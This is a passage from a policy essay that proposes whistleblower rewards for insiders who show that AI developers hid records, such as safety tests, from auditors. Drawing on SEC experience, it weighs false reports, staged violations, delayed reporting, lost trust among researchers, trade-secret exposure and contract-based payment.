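The SEC doesn't require whistleblowers to report inside the company first, but it may increase the award if they do. Grunewald notes that they can still collect an award if the company then reports itself. Requiring people to report internally first would be riskier in concealment cases, because it would warn whoever hid the record. Whistleblowers could instead leave a sealed, dated report with the regulator before raising the matter internally. The company would then have a chance to correct an honest omission, and the whistleblowers would keep their claim to an award if it didn't.

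The chips bill would require the government to decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. But it says only that the government "may" pay an award, so a successful whistleblower could receive nothing. An AI scheme could pay a fixed sum when the auditor confirms that a record was missing, and add a share of any later penalty. The fixed sum would make payment more likely and faster, and the share would give the whistleblower a reason to keep helping during a long case.

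### Would rewards produce false reports?

Rewards probably would produce more false reports, but the extra work for auditors looks manageable. At the rates in the earlier example of tips, 100 companies, 10 of them hiding something, would produce 3 true reports and 4.5 false ones. Suppose a bounty raises the share of hidden problems that insiders report from 30% to 50%, and the share of honest companies with a false report from 5% to 10%. The auditor then gets 5 true reports and 9 false ones. The share of reports that are true falls slightly, from 40% to about 36%, but the auditor uncovers two more hidden problems while investigating four or five more false alarms.

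Experience with the SEC supports this, though two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in 2025. Whistleblowers have to swear that their information is true, and the agency can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims. It barred five that year. AI may add to the problem. Whistleblower lawyers say that AI is causing a surge of tips, though some may lead to compelling cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*), but the SEC's own total fell slightly in 2026. An auditor can limit the damage by paying only for tips about records that it then finds in the company's systems, since a model can write a convincing story but can't easily plant an entry in a sealed log.

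Someone could also stage a violation to claim the reward. Grunewald argues that this rarely pays when the reward comes out of the fine. A company that conspired with an employee would pay a fine of, say, $10 million, and the employee would receive at most $3 million of it. He knows of no case in which a whistleblower tricked an employer into a violation for the money. The argument is weaker when a government or a charity funds the reward, because a manager and an employee could hide a test together and split the payment at no cost to either. The funder should therefore check who hid the record before paying.

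### Would insiders wait for a bigger payment?

A whistleblower who receives a share of the penalty may earn more by letting the wrongdoing continue. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay and did so eight times in 2025. Competition among insiders also discourages waiting, since the SEC generally pays for information it doesn't already have. If four colleagues also know about a hidden test, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it in the next three months, the chance that at least one does is 34%. An insider who would earn nothing after a colleague's report would gain by waiting only if they expected the penalty to grow by more than about 52% in that time.

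That pressure disappears when only one person knows. A fixed payment removes most of the temptation to wait, because the reward doesn't grow over time. The payment could also shrink, for example by 10% for each month after the insider learned of the omission, though the auditor would often struggle to establish that date.

### Damage to trust

Safety researchers need to discuss worrying results openly, and they may hesitate if a colleague could earn millions by reporting the conversation. Managers may also tell fewer people about sensitive tests. This loss of openness is probably the most serious drawback for an AI company, where a few people often have to catch each other's mistakes.

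The record in finance is fairly reassuring. Most insiders who received SEC awards had gone to their company first or knew that it was already aware, and the SEC did not reduce any award in 2025 for interference with internal reporting. But these figures cover only successful whistleblowers and don't measure how many conversations people avoided. Limiting the bounty to records withheld from an auditor would help, because researchers could then disagree about a result, or get it wrong, without giving anyone grounds to claim a bounty.

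Money can also discourage people who would have reported out of conscience. In a survey experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that a small reward could make people less willing to report conduct they considered morally offensive. The cases were imagined, but the result is another reason to doubt that a $30,000 payment would suit AI safety staff. A whistleblower should be free to decline the reward or give it to charity.

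### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A bounty gives employees a reason to collect confidential files, and a collection of evidence about dangerous models would attract thieves. The scheme can reduce this risk by paying employees to tell the auditor where a record is, instead of paying for a copy. An employee could give the auditor a job number and a date, and the auditor could retrieve the record on the developer's premises. The chips bill denies awards to people who got their information by breaking federal or state criminal law, with the same exceptions as its rule on compliance staff. An AI scheme could refuse to pay for copied model weights, with no exceptions.

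Insiders' legal protection also depends on whom they tell. Under a 2016 American law, people are not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, as long as they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This doesn't protect someone who tells a private auditor, or who reports a danger that breaks no law. The developer would have to permit those disclosures in the audit contract, or an engineer who made one could lose the bounty in a lawsuit.

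### When no rule is broken

If a developer misleads a voluntary auditor without breaking any law, there is no penalty to share, so a copy of the SEC's scheme would offer the engineer nothing, however important the hidden test was. Legislators could extend the American ban on misleading a listed company's auditor to AI audits, but the penalties would need to be much larger than SB 53's. A fine of 0.5% of revenue would be $25 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue, just enough for the engineer in the first calculation.

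Until then, a contract is the most practical basis for a reward, because the developer can agree to pay for reports that it broke its promise to the auditor, even when it has broken no law. A developer that wants to hide something would probably refuse, so the auditor should publish whether the company accepted the reward term. Investors, insurers and government buyers could also require the term as a condition of doing business.
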